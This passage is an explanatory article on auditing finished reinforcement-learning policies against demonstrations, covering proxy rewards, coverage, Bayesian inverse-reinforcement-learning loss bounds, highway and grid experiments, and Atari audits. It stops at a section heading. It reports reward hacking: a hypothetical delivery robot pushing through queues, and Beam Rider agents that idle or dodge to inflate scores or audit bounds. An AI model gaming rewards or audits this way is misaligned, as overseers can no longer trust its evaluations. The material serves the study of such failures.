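# Auditing a finished AI policy against demonstrations of intended behavior

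## Policies, demonstrations and what an audit compares

In artificial intelligence, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. Engineers sometimes write this rule by hand, but often they train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and shifts toward the actions that raised the score. Auditing a policy means checking, once it is finished, whether it behaves as the people responsible for it want. One source of evidence is demonstrations, which are records of situations and of what a person, or a stand-in for a person, did in them to show the intended behavior. Robotics researchers mostly use demonstrations to build policies. Using them to check a policy built by other means raises different questions, starting with what exactly to compare.

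For a robot that carries parcels along city pavements, the *state* is everything relevant about the present moment, including where the robot is, what it carries and who is standing in front of it. Its *actions* are what it can do next, such as roll forward, turn or stop. A *trajectory* is the alternating sequence of states and actions in one run, ending when the parcel arrives. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) writes the policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. If the robot always does the same thing in the same state, that action has probability 1.

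Training also needs a *reward*, a number for each state and action, and aims for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The delivery company wants parcels to arrive promptly without frightening or hurting anybody. Nobody knows how to write that as a formula, so the company uses a *proxy reward* that it can count, deliveries per hour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the general case with two functions, r* for the designer's real preferences and r̂ for the approximation that the agent optimizes. Roy explains that a designer pictures some scenarios and writes a reward that works in them, but the agent then encounters scenarios that nobody pictured. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, gives the example of robots rewarded for moving a cup of water to the right place. One robot may spill water over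 the electronics on the table, and another may carry the cup to a person and drop it.

*Reward hacking* is behavior that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measures that drop against a reference policy, one that people already accept as adequate, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking has occurred when the policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Suppose the delivery robot learns to push through bus queues. Its deliveries per hour go up, and nobody can detect the fault from that number alone. Detecting it takes evidence from outside the reward, such as a record of how a human courier treats a bus queue.

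### Where the demonstrations come from

The record is independent only if nobody used it to build the policy. If the company had trained the robot to copy its couriers, agreement with those couriers would show little more than that the copying worked. Holding back a tenth of the recordings for the check helps less than it seems to, because the same people made them on the same streets with the same habits. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, devised a way to bound how badly a policy does by a demonstrator's standards. They note that it works for any policy, including one tuned by hand or trained on a different reward. They call a policy learned from the demonstrations the most natural case, though it is the least informative one for an audit.

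The demonstrations must also be free of the designers' mistaken assumptions, which is harder to arrange. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a thought experiment in which an engineer named Alice builds a robot to navigate over grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, so she leaves it out of both the reward and the test situations. A reward that penalized lava would therefore have led to the same behavior in every test. If Alice had also commissioned demonstrations on the same grass and dirt, the robot would have matched them perfectly. The delivery company is in the same position if it forgot about bus queues when it chose the reward, and then had its couriers give demonstrations in the middle of the afternoon, when nobody is queuing, with instructions to be quick.

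Hiring strangers does not fully solve the problem. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 students at two universities who each wrote a missile-defense program from the same specification, without discussing it among themselves. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs. Each program was very reliable on its own, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. If the errors had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. For instance, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only one of the two angles (zero and 180 degrees) at which they do.

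Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Across 48 programs they counted 429 shared failures, where 115 were expected, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. The experiment tested programs, so its results apply to demonstrations only by analogy, but demonstrators who work from the same brief will probably misread it in the same places. This is a greater concern when a model produces the demonstrations. A partly independent check is still worth having. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131.

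The people who check NASA's software are independent of the people who build it in three ways. They have their own expertise, their organization decides what to test, and their budget is separate. For demonstrations, the choice of what to test probably matters most, because whoever picks the situations decides whether a case such as a bus queue is included.

### Actions, situations and aims

The simplest audit compares actions. The auditor feeds each recorded situation to the policy and checks whether it chooses the same action as the demonstrator. This requires only recordings, so the robot never has to move. Testers call it an open-loop test because the policy's choice doesn't affect what comes next in the recording.

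Good policies can fail this comparison. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight networks from different random starting points on the same simple control tasks, and found that on fresh states they chose the same action 51.4% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance. In the pole-balancing task four of the eight reached the maximum score all the same. (The other four did not, so some of the disagreement may be plain bad play.)

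Bad policies can also come close to passing. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) repeat an argument by Ross and Bagnell that if a policy departs from the expert with probability ε at each step and never recovers from the first departure, its loss over H steps can grow like εH². For example, a robot with a 99% chance of matching the courier at each step has a 37% chance of matching throughout a 100-step trip, and if it never recovers, it spends an average of 37 steps lost. This is the pessimistic case, since a robot that rolls straight back onto the pavement loses only a step or two, but the auditor cannot tell from the recordings whether the robot would recover.

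To find out, the auditor has to compare the situations that the policy reaches, and for that the policy must run, in a simulator or on the street, and face the consequences of its own actions (a closed-loop test). The *occupancy measure* μ(s, a) summarizes the result. It is the share of its time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. Laidlaw and colleagues define it with a discount γ, between 0 and 1, that gives later moments less weight:

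μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ]

The sum counts the visits, E averages over possible runs, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The policy's average reward is then a sum over the same shares, taken across all states and actions:

J = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

So two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same average reward under every reward function of this form, including the one nobody managed to write down. Invented figures for the courier and the robot show what happens when the measures differ.

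| State and action | Courier's share of time | Robot's share of time | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving on clear pavement | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting for people to pass | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pushing through a queue | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |

The robot averages 0.95 on the proxy and 0.75 on the true reward, while the courier averages 0.90 on both. An auditor cannot see the true reward, but can see that the robot spends a fifth of its time doing something the courier never does. The auditor cannot tell from these shares of time alone whether that behavior is bad, because a robot that spent a fifth of its time on a quieter parallel street would stand out just as much.

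The auditor may therefore try to infer what the demonstrators wanted and judge the policy by that. This requires a model of how behavior reveals aims. Brown and Niekum use one in which a demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c · Q(s, a)), where Q is the total reward to come if the demonstrator takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards, and c sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. Suppose a courier either cares only about speed, which makes crossing a flower bed one unit better than walking round it, or also cares about the flowers, which makes walking round one unit better. With c = 1, the courier who cares about the flowers walks round 73% of the time, and the courier who cares only about speed does so 27% of the time. Five walks round in a row are therefore about 148 times as likely if the courier cares about the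 flowers.

For each likely reward function, the auditor calculates the *policy loss*, which is how much less reward the policy gets than the best possible policy would. Brown and Niekum then report a level that the loss stays below for, say, 95% of the likely reward functions. They need a range because infinitely many reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. A robot can do well on this comparison while taking a route that no courier ever took. However, the result depends on the model. If the couriers walked round the bed because it was muddy that week, and the model doesn't account for mud, the 148 to 1 figure is worthless.

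### Coverage

All three comparisons are weaker where the demonstrations contain little or no data. *Coverage* is how far the demonstrations include the situations and actions that the policy under audit reaches. It depends on both the demonstrations and the policy, so the same recordings may cover a cautious robot well and miss half of what a bolder one does. A policy is *off-distribution* in situations that the demonstrations rarely or never contain. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a policy that copies its expert wherever possible loses reward only on runs that reach states missing from the demonstrations. In those states, neither the learner nor an auditor with the same recordings knows what the expert would do.

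However, the absence of an action from the demonstrations is evidence against it only if the demonstrators were in a situation where they could have taken it. Couriers who met a hundred bus queues and pushed through none of them have given some evidence against pushing, but they would have given none if they had never met a queue.

Demonstrations are most likely to miss rare situations. Suppose a ball rolls out in front of the courier on one trip in 1,000, and the company records 1,000 trips. If the trips are independent, the probability that none of them includes the ball is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The company would have to record roughly 3,000 trips to get that probability below 5%. But a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would encounter the ball about ten times a day.

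More demonstrations do not help an audit if they are recorded in the wrong situations. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) study the related problem of estimating one policy's results from another policy's data. They split the estimate into a part that the data cover and a part that they do not. If rewards in the uncovered part are known only to lie between 0 and 1, that part can contribute anything from zero to the share of time the policy spends there. Suppose that share is 10%, and the auditor knows for certain that the covered 90% earns 0.8 on average, which contributes 0.72. The policy's overall average then lies between 0.72 and 0.82, and a million more demonstrations of covered situations would not narrow that range. In practice, the auditor would also have to infer the 0.8, because demonstrations record actions rather than rewards.

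An extra assumption can narrow the gap. Khan and colleagues assume that average outcomes change only gradually between similar situations, so the average outcome in a covered situation limits what it can be in similar uncovered ones. How tight the limits are depends on how gradual the change is and on what counts as similar. For example, a ball in the road may look much the same to a camera whether or not a child is running after it. Another response is to drop the uncovered situations and report on the rest. *DOLCE* (2025) objects that such trimming usually changes the population that the estimate describes, which defeats the purpose when the uncovered cases are the ones of interest. Auditors are often interested in those uncovered cases.

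### What deployment changes

Once the robot is at work, the auditor has logs of the policy's own behavior and no longer has to guess at coverage. The auditor can compare the situations in the logs with those in the demonstrations, list the ones that were never demonstrated, and request demonstrations of them. Asking one courier to deal with a rolling ball replaces some 3,000 trips spent waiting for a ball to appear. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) reports simulations in which a robot needed fewer demonstrations to reach high confidence in its policy when it asked for them from particular states. Brown and Niekum imagine a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed and could keep requesting demonstrations until the bound on its policy loss was small enough.

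Replaying a log verifies the record, as Liu points out, but cannot establish that whoever kept it was honest, let alone that the behavior was right. A log also contains only what has happened so far. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a learner who may consult the expert at every state it visits still faces, in the worst case, a loss of the order of |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states, H the length of each run and N the number of runs. A learner who can only watch a deterministic expert achieves the same rate. Their result is about learning, but the reason for it also applies to auditing, because asking the expert helps only with situations that have come up, and in a large world many have not.

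There are also situations that nobody will stage with a real child. Bharadhwaj's proposal suits these better because it uses human judgments instead of demonstrations. Auditors review segments of the robot's trajectory and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable.

### False alarms and missed faults

An auditor can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* flags an acceptable policy, and a *missed fault* passes an unacceptable one. Both depend on what counts as acceptable. Trinh and colleagues set the limit at a chosen level of policy loss, on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is a policy that acts at random. In their paper, a "positive" is the robot's declaration that it is good enough, so a "false positive" is a missed fault, not a false alarm.

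A stricter audit accepts fewer bad policies but rejects more good ones. Trinh and colleagues compare their method with simple rules, one of which accepts a policy only if it matches every held-out demonstration. Under that rule, a delivery robot would fail for passing a lamp post on the left where the courier passed it on the right. A rule requiring only 95% agreement would tolerate that difference, but a robot that behaves well except in bus queues might also pass if queues make up less than 5% of the recordings.

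When the demonstrations don't cover a situation, passing the robot risks missing a fault, and flagging it raises a false alarm whenever the robot does something sensible that no courier had reason to do. The accurate entry for such a situation is therefore "not checked".

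## Three simulated highway drivers judged from one demonstration

Brown and Niekum judge a policy by what the demonstrator seems to have wanted, so they can assess the policy even in places the demonstrator never went. They tried this method on a simulated highway.

The highway has three lanes, with off-road ground on either side. The agent's car is faster than the traffic, so it keeps catching up with other cars. At each step it can stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. Brown and Niekum built three policies to drive it. The "right-safe" driver avoids other cars, stays on the road and favors the right-hand lane. The "on-road" driver also stays on the road, but ignores other cars and changes lanes at random. The "nasty" driver stays on the road and tries to hit other cars. The only evidence of the intended behavior was one demonstration of 100 consecutive steps, in which the car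 changed lanes at random without colliding or leaving the road.

Brown and Niekum produced the demonstration and the three policies by writing a reward by hand for each and training a program on it, so no person drove in this experiment. Because none of the three policies learned from the demonstration, this was an audit of finished policies. The audit was not independent, since Brown and Niekum chose the faults, the demonstration and the facts that the audit could take into account. They repeated the test 20 times and averaged the results.

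### From recorded actions to a limit on policy loss

The method starts from *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain a given behavior. The Bayesian version assigns a probability to each of a range of candidate rewards.

Brown and Niekum assume that the reward in a situation is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the values of the features in situation s and w lists their weights. Five of the six highway features record which lane or strip the car is in, and the sixth records whether it is in a collision. The absolute values of the weights must add up to 1. Otherwise, doubling every weight would double every loss without changing which behavior is best.

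A candidate reward gains probability when it makes the recorded actions look sensible. For a set of demonstrations D, its likelihood is

P(D | R) = ∏ exp(c · Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c · Q*(s, b))

The product runs over the recorded pairs of situation and action, and the sum runs over every available action b. Q* and c, the demonstrator's assumed skill, mean the same as in the example of the courier and the flower bed. Suppose the car is closing on another, only the left lane is free, and the demonstrator moves left. If the candidate reward includes a heavy penalty for collisions, moving left has a probability close to 1. If neither collisions nor the choice of lane affects the candidate reward, the three actions are equally good and moving left has a probability of one third. After six different moments like this one, the first candidate is about 729 times as likely as the second. The moments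 have to be different because Brown and Niekum count each pair of situation and action only once. They found that frequent repeats could distort the result.

There are infinitely many possible weights, so a computer has to sample them. It starts from one set of weights, changes them slightly, works out the best behavior under the new weights, and calculates the new likelihood. It moves to the new weights if they explain the demonstration better, and if they explain it worse, it moves only some of the time, less often the worse they are. Over a long run this procedure, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, visits each region of weights in proportion to its probability. Brown and Niekum ran it for 10,000 steps in their grid-world experiments, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which left about 495 sampled rewards. Working out the best behavior thousands of times is slow, and a later version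 for Atari games was designed to avoid it.

For each sampled reward R, the auditor calculates the policy loss:

Z = V*(R) − V^π(R)

V*(R) is the total discounted reward the best possible policy would earn under R, and V^π(R) is the total the audited policy would earn. On the highway the discount is 0.9, so the weights on successive steps add up to 10. Since the reward for a single step can vary by at most 1, no policy's loss can exceed 10.

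The auditor then sorts the losses and reads off the level that 95% of them stay at or below, which in finance is called the 0.95 *value at risk*. With 495 samples, the plain estimate would be the 471st smallest loss. That estimate could be too low by chance, so Brown and Niekum go a little further up the list, to position

k = ⌈Nα + F⁻¹(1 − δ) · √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

Here N is the number of samples, α is 0.95, and F⁻¹(1 − δ) is about 1.645 for 95% confidence. This gives the 478th smallest loss. The 95% confidence covers only sampling error. Moving seven places up the ranked losses does not correct for a wrong list of features or a demonstrator who was less careful than c implies.

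### Why the feature counts ranked the safe driver last

Brown and Niekum compared this bound with a simpler one that doesn't require inferring the demonstrator's aims. A policy's *feature counts*, μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature over a run, such as the time spent in the right-hand lane. If the demonstrator drives as well as possible, the loss of a policy π is w · (μ* − μ(π)), where μ* holds the demonstrator's counts. The weights w are unknown, so the bound uses the ones that make the loss largest. These put all the weight on the feature whose counts differ most, so the bound equals the size of that difference.

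| Driver | Average collisions | Feature-count bound | Inferred-reward bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| On-road | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Nasty | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranked the right-safe driver, the only safe one, last and the on-road driver, which ignores traffic, first. A demonstrator that changes lanes at random spends about a third of its time in the right-hand lane, for a count of roughly 3.3 out of 10. A car that never left that lane would have a count of 10, so the difference could be as large as 6.7. The right-safe driver sometimes has to leave the lane to avoid a car, which is probably why its bound is 5.51 rather than 6.7. The on-road driver uses the lanes much as the demonstrator did. Its collisions add little to the difference because they take up little time and a step spent in a collision counts no more than a step spent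 in an unusual lane.

The right-safe driver would lose 5.51 only under a reward that penalizes the right-hand lane and depends on nothing else. The demonstration makes such a reward very improbable, because the demonstrator kept driving in that lane when it could have avoided the lane. But the demonstrator repeatedly moved out of the way of other cars, so most of the probable rewards penalize collisions. The nasty driver does badly under those rewards, while the right-safe driver loses little by staying on the right.

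The inferred-reward bounds rank the drivers correctly, but they would be less useful for a pass-or-fail decision. The bounds for a driver with no collisions and one with 13.65 collisions differ by only 0.24, on a scale that runs to 10. A limit of 1 would have separated the two, but a limit of 1.2 would have passed the on-road driver and a limit of 0.8 would have failed all three drivers. The auditor cannot tell from the demonstration which limit to choose. The published figures are also averages over 20 repetitions, and an auditor with one demonstration would have the result of only one repetition.

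The list of features limits what this audit can catch. The car receives a signal from the simulator when it is tailgating, but tailgating is not one of the six reward features. A policy could therefore tailgate other cars for the whole run without touching them, and no candidate reward would penalize it.

### One demonstration against 23,146

Brown and Niekum used 200 random grid worlds to test how many demonstrations the method needs. Each world has 81 cells, and each cell has one of eight kinds of terrain whose value the auditor doesn't know. Moves go in the intended direction 70% of the time and slip to one side otherwise. In each demonstration, a simulated demonstrator acted perfectly for 100 steps. The average bound on the policy loss fell from 0.94 after one demonstration to 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. These bounds were at or above the true loss in 98% of cases.

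An older guarantee by Syed and Schapire would require 23,146 demonstrations to reach the bound of 0.94 that the new method reached with one. After one demonstration, the older guarantee bounds the loss at 142.59, though no loss in these worlds can exceed 10. This bound shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so it falls below 10 only after more than 200 of them.

The two methods give different guarantees, which accounts for part of the difference. Syed and Schapire's guarantee depends on measuring how often the demonstrator encounters each feature, and it holds for any weights on those features. Brown and Niekum's bound holds only if their model of the demonstrator is right, but that model lets them use what the demonstrator chose as well as where the demonstrator went. If one path at a fork leads through mud, for example, a single choice is evidence about how much mud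 matters to the demonstrator, provided that the auditor knows where both paths lead. The auditor therefore needs a known environment or a faithful simulator. The auditor must also know the relevant features, so that there are eight weights to learn instead of 81 separate values, and have a fair idea of the demonstrator's skill.

Restricting the possible rewards reduces the number of demonstrations needed in other settings too. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that sees one correct answer to each question, though many others would have been equally correct. They prove that the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, however many possible answers there are. If 20 yes-or-no settings determine the reward, there are about a million candidates, but the natural logarithm of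 that number is only about 14. Adding another setting doubles the number of candidates but raises the logarithm by just 0.7. The result requires the true reward to be among the candidates, an assumption that fails in the tailgating case.

In the comparison with Syed and Schapire, the policy under audit had been learned from the demonstrations, so those figures come from a learner evaluating its own policy. Brown and Niekum ran another test that is closer to an audit. They took the best policy for the true reward and made it choose a wrong action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With nine perfect demonstrations, the bound was still high enough in more than 95% of the worlds. With only one, it was too low more often as the number of wrong actions increased, unless they used the very cautious 0.99 value at risk.

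### Overrating the demonstrator

The parameter c sets how the audit interprets a demonstrator's mistakes. Brown and Niekum simulated a careless demonstrator who took the best action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. With c between about 1 and 10, the bounds were nearly always at least as high as the true loss and still tighter than the feature-count bound. With c at 50, the bounds were often lower than the true loss, so an auditor relying on them would have passed policies that were worse than the bounds indicated.

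Suppose a mistaken action is worse than the right one by 0.1 under the true reward. With c = 5, the mistake is 61% as likely as the right action under the model. With c = 50, it is less than 1% as likely, so after a few such mistakes, a false reward under which they were good decisions will look more probable than the true one. The sampled rewards then cluster around the false one, and the bound becomes narrow and wrong.

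Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, show that underestimating a demonstrator's skill does less harm than overestimating it. The true reward remains among the best explanations at any assumed level of skill if the demonstrator never errs, but its likelihood falls exponentially as the assumed skill rises if the demonstrator does err. An auditor who is unsure should therefore assume less skill. This loosens the bound and causes more false alarms, but assuming too much skill leads to missed faults.

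An auditor can also measure a demonstrator's skill. Ghosal and colleagues suggest giving people a known reward, recording how they pursue it, and choosing the value of c that best fits their behavior. In their tests, five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards were enough for a useful estimate. A delivery company could ask its couriers to spend an hour following a written scoring rule before they demonstrate what they think is right. This approach assumes the couriers are as careful in ordinary work as in the exercise.

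A single number may be too crude, because people attend to some things more than others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee, carefully keeping the coffee away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to a person. On the simulated highway, the method interpreted random lane changes as a sign that the demonstrator had no lane preference, but an inattentive human driver drifting between lanes could have produced the same recording.

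Merker and colleagues sort the features into those the teacher handled reliably, those the teacher neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. They keep what the demonstrations imply about the first group, discard what they imply about the second, and assume that the third has weights near zero. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements that differ on a neglected feature and asks which is better. In simulations with few questions, this method did up to 30.8% better than the standard way of choosing questions. For an auditor, the sorting may be as useful as the questions, since it identifies the features on which the demonstrations are poor evidence.

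### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

Trinh and colleagues turn the bound into a stopping rule. A robot collects demonstrations until the 0.95 value at risk of its policy loss falls below a chosen limit. Raw losses mean different things in different tasks, so the rule uses the scale from 0 (the best possible policy) to 1 (a random one):

normalized loss = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^random)

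A limit of 0.3 then means that the policy may forgo at most 30% of what separates perfect behavior from random behavior.

Trinh and colleagues tested limits from 0.1 to 0.5 in four simulated tasks: a grid world, a highway, a moon landing, and a robot arm that must avoid lava. A program supplied the demonstrations, which were all optimal in the main tests. They compared their rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations in a row, and the other is the held-out test described earlier. They scored each rule from 0 to 1, deducting points for stopping too early and for failing to stop when the policy was good enough.

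In the grid world and on the highway, the new rule scored close to 1 and used at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out test. The rule that waits for the policy to stop changing used even fewer, but it was much less accurate, since a policy can stay the same just because the last few demonstrations were alike. The held-out test was about as accurate as the new rule, with no statistically significant difference, so the new rule's main advantage over it was needing fewer demonstrations. The older guarantees need far more demonstrations than any of these. Syed and Schapire's would require 146,166 for a limit of 0.5 and more than 3.6 million for a limit of 0.1.

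Eleven people then gave demonstrations in the grid world and on the highway. With a limit of 0.3, the new rule ended the demonstrations after people had shown the right action in 22% of the grid world's states and 25% of the highway's, while the simpler rules required between 45% and 69%. The participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had written their own rewards for the highway, yet 8% of their demonstrations there contradicted those rewards. In a separate simulation, the rate of wrongly declaring a policy good enough stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were faulty.

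In all these tests the policy learned from the demonstrations and improved as they came in. A finished policy doesn't improve, so if it is bad, its loss will stay above the limit however many demonstrations arrive, and an auditor following the rule will keep collecting more. The upper bound alone can't distinguish a bad policy from a shortage of evidence, but the auditor can also check the low end of the sorted list of losses. If even the low end, say the 5% point, is above the limit, the policy has failed. If the limit lies between the low end and the high end, the auditor needs more demonstrations.

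Trinh and colleagues also offer a version for cases where an acceptable policy already exists. It tests whether the new policy beats the old one by a chosen percentage, using a low quantile of the improvement instead of a high quantile of the loss. An auditor may well find this comparison more natural, but the formula divides the improvement by the old policy's total reward, so a better policy looks worse if that total is negative. An increase from −10 to −5, for example, counts as a change of −50%.

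Trinh and colleagues let the robot choose where to ask for a demonstration. It picked the state with the highest bound on its loss, which reduced the number of states they had to demonstrate by about 13%. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a high loss from one starting point may be due to a bad decision much later in the trip, in which case it would be better to ask about the later decision.

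Bajgar and colleagues' own method is to request the demonstration that should reveal most about whether the policy's actions are right, nearly right or wrong. In a grid of 100 cells with only two starting points, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited cells found a policy with no loss within 50 requests, and did better than choosing requests by the highest loss. In a smaller grid where the trip could start anywhere, the two approaches did about equally well. Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of requests, the first such result for demonstrators who make mistakes. The limit is extremely loose, at more than a trillion requests for the 100-cell grid with four actions and a discount of 0.9. They too assume that the demonstrator's skill is known.

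### Features in place of situations

The demonstrations no longer have to cover every situation, only every feature that affects the reward. A demonstrator who walks around one patch of mud provides evidence about every patch in the grid, including those that no demonstration reached. Similarly, a few swerves on the simulated highway are evidence that the driver should avoid collisions in every lane. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to a kind of driving test for artificial agents, and proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify an agent's values across infinitely many environments.

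An auditor needs to know how much a feature matters, and its appearance in the demonstrations may not show this. Brown and Niekum give a small example with white cells and red cells. A single demonstration goes around the red cells, which shows that red is worse than white but not by how much. A second starting point has a shortcut across red. Under the single most likely reward, red is only slightly worse than white, so the best policy takes the shortcut. A policy chosen to keep the value at risk low goes the long way round. An auditor could settle the matter with a demonstration from the second starting point, where avoiding red conflicts with taking the shorter path.

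If every muddy cell in a park is also steep, no number of walks there will reveal whether people were avoiding the mud or the slope. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. They therefore choose a varied set of environments first, then decide what to ask in each. An audit that passes a delivery robot in the park could miss a fault that appears in a town with flat, muddy streets, and more demonstrations in the park would not reveal it.

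All of this assumes that somebody can list the features, which is hard to do for text. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models, using the models' own internal representations of a text as its features. Their "expert" was a model they had trained to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier in place of human judges. They inferred its reward by comparing its outputs with those of the original model. Uncertainty about a text's reward correlated strongly with the text's distance from the training data (0.989), so it could warn an auditor that a case is off-distribution. Some of that correlation comes from the form of the model, because unusual feature values automatically produce more uncertainty in a weighted sum of features. The warning also cannot reflect differences that the features do not capture,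 because texts that differ only in those ways get the same reward and the same uncertainty.

Rare features are as hard to cover as rare situations. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) uses, in one proof, a rare context whose correct answer depends on a feature that matters nowhere else. If that context is missing from the sample, the demonstrations contain no information about it, even when the demonstrator is perfect. If the auditor can treat the ball that rolls into the road as one more obstacle, ordinary demonstrations of steering around obstacles will cover it. But if the ball matters because a child may be running after it, and nothing else in the recordings involves a child, the company still has to wait for a ball to appear or stage the event.

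## Atari agents that stall, and one that outplays its demonstrators

The highway audit required a list of features and the best way to drive under every candidate reward. Both are impractical to obtain for an Atari game, because the policy sees only an image of the screen, and training an agent to play well under one candidate reward takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, the 10,000 sampling steps in the grid worlds would have taken over 11 years. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid both problems with a method called Bayesian REX (Bayesian Reward Extrapolation), which samples 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. They used it to judge policies in five Atari games, and it made both kinds of audit error.

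### Inferring a reward from ranked runs

Bayesian REX uses only comparisons of which of two recorded runs was better, without judging whether each recorded action was a good choice. Each game had 12 demonstrations, which make 66 pairs. Brown and colleagues did not use human players. They saved versions of an agent as it learned from the real game score, recorded a run from each version, and ranked the runs by score. They covered the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the method could not read them.

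A neural network turns four successive frames of the game into 64 numbers, which are used as the features. Brown and colleagues trained this network on the demonstrations with several tasks, such as predicting the action taken between two moments, estimating the time between them, reconstructing the screen, and picking the better of two clips, and then froze it. As in the highway example, the reward at each moment is a weighted sum of the features, but here the features are learned rather than chosen by hand.

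If Φ is the total of each feature over a run, the likelihood of a set of weights w is

P(ranking | w) = ∏ exp(w · Φⱼ) / (exp(w · Φᵢ) + exp(w · Φⱼ))

where the product covers every pair in which run j ranks above run i. Weights that give the better run a total 3 units higher make that ranking 95% likely, and weights that give both runs the same total make it 50% likely. The formula does not involve the best possible play, so trying new weights takes only a few multiplications. Brown and colleagues sampled 200,000 rewards for each game, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th of the rest.

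To audit a policy, they let it play 100 games, averaged the feature totals, and calculated its return under each sampled reward. They report the mean of these returns and the 5th percentile, which 95% of the returns reach or exceed. This lower bound is the value at risk from the highway experiment, applied to return instead of loss because calculating the loss would again require the best possible play. The returns have no natural unit, so a bound of 8 is meaningful only in comparison with another policy's bound. The totals are also undiscounted, so an Atari policy can keep increasing its total by lasting longer, whereas no total on the highway could exceed 10.

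The method needs bad runs as well as good ones. On small grids, Brown and colleagues gave it 30 ranked random walks, and the policy trained on the inferred reward had an average loss of 0.006. With 30 flawless demonstrations, each labeled as better than random walks, the loss was 0.034. A delivery company using this method would also want recordings of couriers who do the job badly.

### Doing nothing in Beam Rider

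In Beam Rider, the player steers a ship and shoots at enemies. Policies A to D are the same agent saved at four stages of training on the true game score. A fifth policy never presses a button, and its ship survives until the emulator stops the game.

| Policy | Predicted mean | Lower bound | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
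| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

An auditor who looked only at the mean would choose the policy that does nothing. Among the policies that play, the better ones last longer, so a reward that adds a small amount for every step ranks them correctly. The idle policy averages about 0.001 per step against policy D's 0.019, but it lasts 34 times as long, so its total is higher.

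The lower bound exposes the idle policy because the sampled rewards give different values to an idle step. In the worst 5% of them, each step scores about −0.016 or lower, which adds up to −1,557 or lower over nearly 100,000 steps. The length of the run therefore inflates both the mean return and the spread. The wider spread helps flag a long run of bad play, but a long run of good play in unfamiliar situations could look just as risky.

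Brown and colleagues also tested a subtler cheat. A policy trained with an earlier version of Bayesian REX had learned to alternate between pressing left and right, which keeps the ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes. They judged only the first 2,000 steps so that game length would not affect the comparison. The dodging policy scored 2 points and got a bound of 10.2, while a policy trained on the true score made 2,135 points and got a bound of 19.5. But a third policy, trained on the reward that Bayesian REX had inferred, got the highest bound, 38.1, with only 649 points. Its training had raised the same quantity that the audit measures, so its high bound is weak evidence that it plays well.

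### Two errors in Breakout

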